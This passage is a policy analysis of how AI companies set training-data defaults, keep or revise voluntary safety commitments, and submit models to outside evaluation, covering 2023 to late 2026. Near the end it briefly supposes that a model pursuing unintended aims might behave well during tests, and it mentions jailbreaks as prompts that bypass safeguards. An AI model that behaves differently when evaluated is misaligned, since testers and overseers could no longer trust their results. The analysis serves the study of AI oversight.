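Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on an organisation's data unless the organisation explicitly opts in, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial customers, Microsoft excludes people signed in with a work or school account, and xAI doesn't train on business customers' content. Google doesn't train on Gemini data from employer-managed accounts, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats*.

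Bargaining power probably explains much of this difference. A law firm with 500 staff may owe its clients confidentiality, and it can refuse to buy an assistant that trains on their documents. The seller would then lose 500 subscriptions, whereas it loses only one when a consumer objects and leaves. Most firms would also opt out if they had to, so training by default would give the seller little extra data and would arouse a lot of suspicion.

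Paid plans such as ChatGPT Plus and Pro and Claude Pro and Max can still include training unless the user refuses. But some consumers get the same default as business customers. Microsoft doesn't train on what Personal and Family subscribers type into Copilot inside Word or Excel, although it may train on what they type into the separate Copilot app. Those subscribers never negotiated for this, so a company's wish to keep its office software trusted can also shape the default.

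Small businesses have much less bargaining power than a large law firm. In October 2026, Meta changed its terms for business accounts so that it could use content from websites connected to them to "train" and improve its products. The change could have affected the ceramics shop if its owner advertised on Instagram. After artists and shop owners protested, Meta moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the permission to advertising and business products (Cole, 2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*). By 5 November it had put the terms on hold (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*). None of these businesses could have negotiated with Meta alone, but public anger gave them some of the influence of a large customer.

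### Anthropic's question with an answer filled in

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they had turned the setting on, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). On 28 August that year, it announced that it would ask every consumer whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to choose, after which they could not use Claude until they did. Anthropic also lengthened its data retention, and now stores new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

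Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, and requiring an answer resembles active choice. But according to All Things How, the pop-up's training switch was already on, beside a button marked "Accept", so a user who just clicked "Accept" to get back to her work agreed to training. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that training was also already on when new users signed up.

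The arrangement is hard to classify because the effect of doing nothing depended on whether a person kept using Claude. Anyone who kept using it without changing the setting was included in training, but the new terms covered only new and resumed chats, so people who never opened Claude again were left out. For anyone who used the product, it worked as an opt-out with an unusually visible notice.

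Nobody who kept using Claude could miss the window, and the deadline stopped people from putting off the decision indefinitely. But people open a chatbot to get something done, so many probably answered in a hurry, which is when the default had its largest effect in White and colleagues' donation experiments. A window with neither option selected would have forced the same decision without giving hurried users' data to the company by default.

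Companies can use "asking" to mean either requesting consent or giving notice of an opt-out. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, Microsoft promised that "we will always ask first". It committed to telling consumers about the opt-out at least 15 days before training began, but it would then train on the data of anyone who ignored the notice, without waiting for an answer.

### Meta and European users' public posts

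Meta says it trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on conversations with its assistant. It told Europeans about such plans in 2024, in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, but suspended them after regulators raised concerns. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, and on 27 May it began training on European adults' public posts. Users received notices with a link to an objection form.

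People who complete Meta's form, *Object to your information being used for AI at Meta*, get an email confirming that Meta won't use their public information or AI chats for future development of its generative models. Meta warns on the form that it may still process information about them that other people post, such as a friend's public photo of them or a caption that names them. Meta also asks for a reason, though Comparitech notes that giving one is optional. The question may still discourage people who think they have to justify themselves.

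A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. After a preliminary examination in urgent proceedings, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, because the company had no equally effective but less intrusive way to reach its aim and had taken steps to limit the harm. The court took into account that the posts were already public and that users could keep theirs out of the training by objecting or making them private.

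The opt-out therefore helped justify the default. That reasoning is convincing only if people know about the form and can use it easily. The court had little evidence on either point four days before training began. The opt-out also does little for people who appear in other users' posts and have no Meta account.

The privacy group noyb, which had threatened Meta with legal action, then commissioned a survey of about 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7 percent said they wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. Noyb had a stake in the result, and many of the other 93 percent may not care either way. Still, the figure makes it very hard to argue that the default matches what most users want. If the default doesn't match, the number of users who have objected mainly measures how many noticed the form and bothered to fill it in.

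Users elsewhere have fewer rights. *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (Axios, 2024) reported that only people in Europe and Brazil could opt out. A year later, a popular post on X told users to submit a Meta form to keep their data out of training, but PolitiFact found that the form only let people report answers containing their personal information. When Cole checked in October 2026, the objection option did not appear for an American location. Americans can still make their posts private, delete them or stop using the chatbot. In September 2026, Meta also announced a separate opt-out for visual data from its smart glasses, according to *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026).

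### How many people opt out?

None of the six companies appears to publish the share of users who have refused training. Outsiders can't count these refusals the way they can count refusals in robots.txt, because each user's setting is stored in a private account. The best available evidence comes from other decisions about personal data.

A low opt-out rate can rise quickly when people hear about a use of their data that they dislike. England's national data opt-out lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning, and roughly one patient in 20 has used it. More than a million opted out in about a month in mid-2021, when a plan to collect family doctors' records in a central database got heavy press coverage. The government postponed the plan.

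Australia switched its national electronic health record from opt-in to opt-out. Under the opt-in system, about a quarter of the population had a record by mid-2018. The government then said it would create one for everyone who didn't object by the end of January 2019, and 9.9 percent opted out. Only 1.9 percent had opted out in a 2016 trial in two regions. A loud public argument about privacy and police access during the national change probably explains much of the difference. As with organ donor registers, higher enrolment didn't immediately bring matching results, because many of the new records were empty at first.

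The opt-out rate could be higher or lower for chatbot conversations than for health records. Patients may trust a public health service more than an AI company, and they can see how research might help other patients, so they have less reason to opt out. But both health schemes received national publicity, while a chatbot's training setting rarely does. Australians who stayed in also got a record their doctors could use, whereas chatbot users get the same assistant whether or not they contribute data, except where the company ties features to the setting, as Google does.

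Apple's App Tracking Transparency shows what can happen when companies must ask users instead of relying on a default. Before April 2021, an iPhone app could read an identifier that let advertisers follow users across other companies' apps, unless they had found the setting that blocked it. Since then, each app has had to show a standard prompt before tracking users, who can allow tracking or ask the app not to track. Analytics companies' estimates of the share who agree range from a quarter to a half, partly because they count different groups of users.

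If 1,000 chatbot users behaved like English patients, about 50 would opt out of training, and if they behaved like Australians in 2018, about 100 would. If they were asked for permission and answered as iPhone users answer Apple's tracking prompt, between 500 and 750 would refuse. These figures are only illustrations, because people may object more to advertisers tracking them than to helping improve a model, or much less than to a company reusing a conversation about their marriage. But the gap is so wide that how a company asks probably matters more than exactly how strongly its users feel.

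Apple's prompt also had a limited effect on what apps did afterwards. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple had made it harder to follow individuals with its own identifier, but many apps still contained tracking software, and a few derived a substitute identifier from the phone's other characteristics. Apple could at least withhold its identifier from an app after a user refused, whereas no outside party can withhold a conversation from the chatbot company that already stores it.

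### When the firm that gains designs the way out

Willis's four conditions describe how a firm gets people to abandon a default that costs it money. With chatbots, the default already benefits the firm, so the same conditions help keep it in place. The company can reach users every time they open the app, but has no commercial reason to remind them of the setting. Users leave the setting on when they are confused or undecided. They may not know whether "Improve the model" includes their old chats or uploaded files, and many have no firm view about training.

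American banks made it as easy as possible for customers to leave the overdraft default. A chatbot company could put the same effort into helping users refuse training, for example with a "don't train on this" button beside every conversation, but most leave the switch a few menus deep. The default can keep users in training without the company hiding anything, and some companies do give prominent warnings. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reports that Gemini has shown users a notice that people review some saved chats, along with which setting to turn off. But turning off that setting also disconnects Gmail and Maps.

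Apple wrote the permission question for apps it mostly didn't own. It wasn't neutral, since it also sells advertising, but app developers couldn't preselect "Allow" or move the refusal to a second page. Chatbot companies write their own questions about training, without an intermediary.

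## Do AI companies keep safety commitments they were free to refuse?

AI companies have even more control over their safety commitments than over their users' data. Each company decides whether to make a promise and sometimes helps write it. A commitment restrains a company only if the company decides to sign it, to do what it promised, and to keep doing so when that becomes expensive.

Inertia is a weak explanation for why a company doesn't sign a safety commitment. The ceramics shop owner may never have seen her platform's AI setting, but governments have usually invited a handful of large developers by name and in public. A company that declines has made an active choice, so what it expects to gain or lose should matter more than inertia. Inertia could matter more after signing, since writing a safety plan takes staff time and a busy company can put it off.

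If companies miss safety commitments mainly because they procrastinate, a public deadline should get most of them to act. If incentives matter more, companies will probably keep the promises that suit their business anyway and neglect those that cost money or expose weaknesses.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

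In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

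The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the abstract's lower figure.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, averaging 34 percent, with eight companies scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company would advertise its model's abilities even without a promise to the White House.

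This pattern fits incentives better than procrastination, but the scores measure published evidence, not behaviour. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it, perhaps because describing its defences would help a thief. That explanation for silence is less convincing for rewards for reporting flaws, which are useful only if people know about them.

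Some scores are probably too generous. The average for watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI-generated content was 92 percent, largely because companies with no audio or image models got full marks automatically. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84 percent. Vaguely worded commitments also made points easier to earn. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got that point for its partnerships with child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

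The promises also covered less than they seemed to. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the promises did not cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. The September version applied to any model that surpassed the company's own best one. Some signatories barely develop models, so a score of zero for protecting model weights is less damning for them than for Meta.

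It's hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything, because a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that began testing because of its promise. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. The 33/50 pollution programme had a similar problem, since it counted cuts that companies had made before they were invited. The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments. It could have reduced the uncertainty by asking each company to report, say, six months later on what it had changed, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future schemes.

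### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed a more demanding set of promises, and four others joined later. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them, according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

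The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as companies that had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

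Sixty percent of the signatories did the part of the promise that was easiest to check, and eight were about ten months late. The missed deadline is evidence against simple procrastination but doesn't rule it out, because the companies had little reason to hurry. They faced no penalty, and most of their customers had probably never heard of the promise. Some may also have had little to write about. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft shortly before it signed.

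A company can publish a framework without promising much in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and oversee risks. They accept that low scores may be natural because this work is new compared with risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Their more serious criticism is that the wording is often too vague to show whether a company has kept its commitments.

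Suppose one developer promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Another promises not to release such a model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to get the dangerous information out of it. If the testers succeed after 50 hours and both developers release their models anyway, only the second has clearly broken its promise. The first can say that it considered its safeguards appropriate. Vague promises therefore make a company look more reliable, because nobody can show that it broke them.

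### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

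The voluntary White House accord sets out four layers of control. A developer should have internal controls that track its models' dangerous abilities and can stop the models from launching cyberattacks, and a dedicated team to run those controls. An external auditor should check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board should review the auditor's reports. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of these practices.

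Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the Trump AI accord and circulated the draft, according to news reports summarised in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The text set no penalties or timetable. Zuckerberg described it as something "the whole industry could come to". A company gives up very little by signing that kind of text, because the drafters need to leave out anything a major competitor would refuse.

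Signing also had political benefits. Earlier that day Trump had promised not to support "guardrails" on AI, but the accord said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Companies that feared such a law could hope to delay it through voluntary measures, as with the 33/50 programme. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected that approach, telling Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

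Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed. Inertia can't explain why they didn't, and not signing doesn't show that they are less careful than the signatories. In the study of the 2023 commitments, Microsoft scored 73 percent and Amazon 67 percent, while Nvidia, which signed the accord, scored 50 percent. Those scores are two years old, but they are a reason not to treat a list of signatures as a ranking of companies by safety.

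#### The first deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed dates for carrying out the accord with the government's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company undertook | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
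| Engage an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates improve on the original text. In January, journalists will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will clearly have missed the deadline. Nobody could check the 2023 commitment to advance AI safety research this way.

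But a company can easily complete most of these steps without becoming any safer. It can hire an auditor in December and give it little to do, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also write their own minimum standards. For the board review, they promised only that they "will aim" to hold a meeting, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

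The pledges are still voluntary, but companies may not feel entirely free to ignore them. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that sells to the government, or needs its permission to export chips, has reason to keep officials happy even if the accord contains no penalty. That pressure lasts only as long as officials care about the accord. The 2023 commitments formally remained in place after the change of president, but the new administration had little reason to enforce promises its predecessor had obtained.

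### Leaving a promise by revising it

A company can get out of a commitment without breaking it by changing the text first. Anthropic did this in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0 no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what competitors do.

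Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

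The argument about competition has some merit. If one of five about equally advanced developers pauses for a year, the other four still release their models. The public faces nearly the same danger, and the developer that cared most about safety loses customers, researchers and influence. A pause helps much more if all five stop.

However, Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause was always going to put it at a disadvantage. Critics could reasonably answer that such a promise is valuable because the company will at some point want to abandon it. If the company can withdraw it then, regulators and customers should have given the promise much less credit from the start. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, found the change understandable but warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

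The two sides disagree mainly about what a pause by one company would achieve. If it would only let less careful developers take the lead, the old promise was a mistake and Anthropic was right to correct it. If a pause by a leading developer would alarm governments or shame competitors into stopping, Anthropic gave up a useful promise. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there is no direct evidence.

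OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is more candid than making a firm promise and later withdrawing it, but it also means one careless competitor can loosen the rules for everyone. The Seoul commitments also give companies a way out, because each company sets its own risk thresholds and can raise them.

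Revisions also distort any count of kept promises. Suppose a company makes five promises, keeps four and deletes the fifth just before it would have applied. Anyone who checks its conduct against the current text will find that it kept four out of four.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. The first four cover September 2023 to May 2025, and the other five have appeared since February 2026. Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign, since nobody in 2023 could foresee how AI systems would develop, and some changes may make a policy stricter. The timing of a change is better evidence of its purpose. If a company loosens a rule shortly before the rule would have delayed a product, the company appears to be avoiding its commitment. A company could remove that suspicion by promising that any loosening will take effect only six months after it is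 announced, which would usually be too late to prevent a delay to a model that is about to launch.

### When a legal duty stands behind the scheme

A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must still comply with the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that provide such models in Europe. The code, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most powerful models. Signing makes it simpler for a company to show that it complies with the Act, which companies that don't sign must do by other means.

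Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that the rest would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the whole code.

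Companies that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promised that their crawlers would follow robots.txt. Meta and xAI made no such promise, but the AI Act still requires them to respect valid objections from copyright holders. They can choose their own method, but they have to persuade the European Commission that it is good enough. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

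The same companies behaved differently under the two schemes. Meta rejected the detailed European code, which was backed by law, and then drafted an accord with no penalties. This fits its incentives, although Meta may also have had political reasons to please the White House. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but refused to sign the accord, so their refusal doesn't reflect a general dislike of safety commitments. Mistral signed the code, but METR still listed it among the companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul.

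California went further with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they have signed a voluntary commitment. They must publish a safety framework of the kind that eight Seoul signatories failed to produce, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

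| Scheme | If a company does nothing | If it breaks its commitment |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | It owes nothing | No penalty and no official monitoring |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | It owes nothing | No penalty, though METR lists signatories without a framework |
| White House accord, 2026 | It owes nothing | No penalty, though outsiders may notice a missed date |
| EU code of practice | It still owes the duties in the AI Act and must prove compliance another way | The Commission can fine it if it has also broken the Act |
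| California's SB 53 | A covered company breaks the law | The state can seek up to $1 million per violation |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that helps explain why these differences matter. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. The voluntary schemes let outsiders observe some of what companies do, but they provide very little power to demand justifications or impose consequences. A journalist can ask a company why it has no auditor, but the company doesn't have to answer.

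SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but it bars a large developer from making such a change quietly. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. A developer that expected to earn far more from an early release might accept the fine, although it would also have to explain itself in court.

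Making companies liable for their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that promises to stop training at a certain level of risk can be penalized if it continues, while one that promises only to "consider" stopping is much less likely to be. The law limits this by listing subjects that every safety framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks and secures its model weights, but it largely lets the company decide how strict its commitments on those subjects are.

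## Who submits AI models for outside evaluation when it is voluntary?

A developer that writes its own safety framework usually also tests its models against it. Outside evaluation gives some of that testing to people who don't profit from the model's release. No US federal law requires it, but nearly all the major American developers have agreed to let the government test their models early. They differ much more in the access they promise to other outsiders.

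### What does a developer hand over?

Testers need access to a model before its public release, and they often need a version without safeguards. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so when it fails to complete a task, the cause may be a refusal rather than a lack of ability. Suppose testers set a model 100 hacking tasks. The public version refuses 70 and completes 20 of the other 30, while a version without safeguards completes 65. The second result is a better guide to what a criminal could do with stolen weights or a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

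The American government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the testing. Testing the model alone can't answer some questions. For example, evaluators need to read internal records and talk to staff to check a company's claim that it would notice a model misbehaving.

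A developer that submits a model for outside evaluation takes several risks. Someone could steal the weights, which would be especially dangerous for a version without safeguards. Testing can also delay a release while competitors launch theirs. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Managers under that pressure are unlikely to welcome another month of outside testing. The testers may also find a problem that the company would rather keep from the government.

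A developer that submits its model gets free testing by specialists who can work in classified settings, and it can tell customers that an outside party has examined the model. A developer that stays out faces no penalty but may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, according to Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

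### Five agreements and one holdout

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST announced at the same time that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break these down by company or say how long the testers had with each model.

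On 24 June 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the lone holdout among major American developers, citing the New York Times. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same.

It is unclear whether Meta has signed up for CAISI testing since June. In September it signed the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor. Under that accord, the company chooses the auditor, who checks its internal controls, whereas CAISI works for the government and tests the model itself. Meta's absence in June can't have been inertia, because officials were publicly asking it to join. Its absence also doesn't show that its models were more dangerous than the others, since a company might stay out to protect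 its secrets or its release dates.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave early government access a more formal basis. Under the order, several agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

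The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer can offer two days and stay within the framework. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. But the review need not delay release if it runs alongside the developer's own final checks. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials had pushed for 14, so companies evidently cared about the length.

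The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Publishing the test would tell attackers what the government worries about and let developers train for it, but keeping it secret means outsiders can't tell whether a developer that submits nothing is avoiding review or has no covered model. Because the threshold concerns hacking, a model unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall below it. CAISI's own agreements cover national security more broadly.

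The order expressly bars reading this part of it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The default is therefore opt-in, and although Congress could still change it, officials can't use the framework to do so.

A White House official said the agencies finished the testing framework on time (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But as of 10 September, the White House had still not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The public knew that the framework was voluntary and tested models' hacking ability. Without the text, outsiders could not check what participating developers had agreed to or what would happen after a bad result.

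### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Five Democratic senators described the episode in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The government cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. It lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

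The order's bar on licensing did not prevent any of this, because the government relied on a different power. A developer deciding whether to volunteer therefore has to guess how officials will treat it either way. Early cooperation might prevent a sudden shutdown, since officials could raise a problem before release, but it also gives them more chances to find a reason for restrictions. Being one of the first two companies to sign an agreement did not protect Anthropic.

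The senators asked what chance a company has to rebut a finding, and what legal authority officials have if they raise the possibility of export controls to get a model changed. Until the government answers, the number of companies that have joined is poor evidence of how many would volunteer without pressure. Self-regulation in the American nuclear industry worked under similar pressure, because a regulator could order a shutdown.

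### Two bills for mandatory access

On 29 September 2026, the day that Trump and six companies signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and required developers to share any new model with the federal government before public release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the episode doesn't show how the Senate would have voted.

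Two weeks earlier, a coalition of campaign groups had urged Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition called the companies' recent voluntary commitments a step forward but argued that they cover only what the companies allow. The handling of access to the two models that caused the trouble in June supports part of that argument, because the government had no procedure designed for the purpose and used export law instead.

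Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the Secure AI Act, which shows in more detail what mandatory access could involve. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA the model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The developer would not need the government's approval to release the model, and could ignore the NSA's advice. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 21 days, or how a developer could dispute the results.

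Under the bill, a developer that failed to give access could be fined at least $100,000, with no upper limit, for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, or about $27 million a day, the minimum fine would be less than 0.4 percent of daily revenue.

### Joining and giving full access

A count of agreements doesn't show whether a developer gives testers ten days with the public version or a month with the safeguards removed. A count of robots.txt files has the same limitation, because both measure what someone has declared.

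In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Lau and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments. All four companies had agreements with CAISI, but only Anthropic and OpenAI offered this deeper access.

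The value of embedded access depends on its terms. Someone with an employee's view of a company can follow up a problem she finds by chance, but an assessor with an agreed scope may need permission to look further. The right to publish matters too. A company could reasonably delay a report for two weeks while engineers fix a security hole, but the same delay could also push a critical report past a product launch, after which fewer customers would act on it.

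An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation also has a reason to avoid offending that company. In September, California began to address who counts as a qualified outsider by passing laws that set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

Even with full access, testers can't establish how safe a developer's future models will be. If they conclude that a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its more capable successor needs a new assessment, whereas safeguards that work well give more reason to expect the successor to be safe too. Testers may also be wrong about the current model, since a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend might behave well during the tests.

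### Which developers stay out?

Participation by the large American developers fits the argument that companies volunteer because refusing suggests they have something to hide. After five of them joined, journalists named Meta as the exception, which could make people wonder what it was hiding. The cost of joining was also small for companies of that size. But the companies may also have joined to win contracts or to stay on good terms with an administration that could switch off their models. With only six companies, it's impossible to tell these explanations apart.

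The argument also depends on participants revealing how good they are. A developer that joins CAISI's programme reveals its model to the government, but the public usually learns only that it took part. A careless developer can therefore join and look as careful as the rest, as heavy polluters did in Responsible Care. The argument works better with officials as the audience, since they see the results.

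Smaller developers have more reason to stay out of voluntary evaluation. Levi and colleagues advise companies to plan for security clearances and staff who can handle classified evaluations. A company with 40 employees would find this much harder than Google would, so little can be inferred about its model from its absence. It also may not know whether its model is capable enough to qualify unless it asks.

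Foreign developers have other reasons not to submit their models. A Chinese company would have to give an unreleased model to the American government, possibly including American intelligence agencies, and the Chinese government might forbid it. The company would probably refuse whether or not the model was dangerous.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can delay government testing by refusing to submit a model, but they can't prevent it. CAISI can download the model after release and test it without the developer's permission. Evaluation before release is still most valuable for these models, because after release everyone else has the model too, and users can strip out its safeguards or train it further. The Secure AI Act therefore covers a model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

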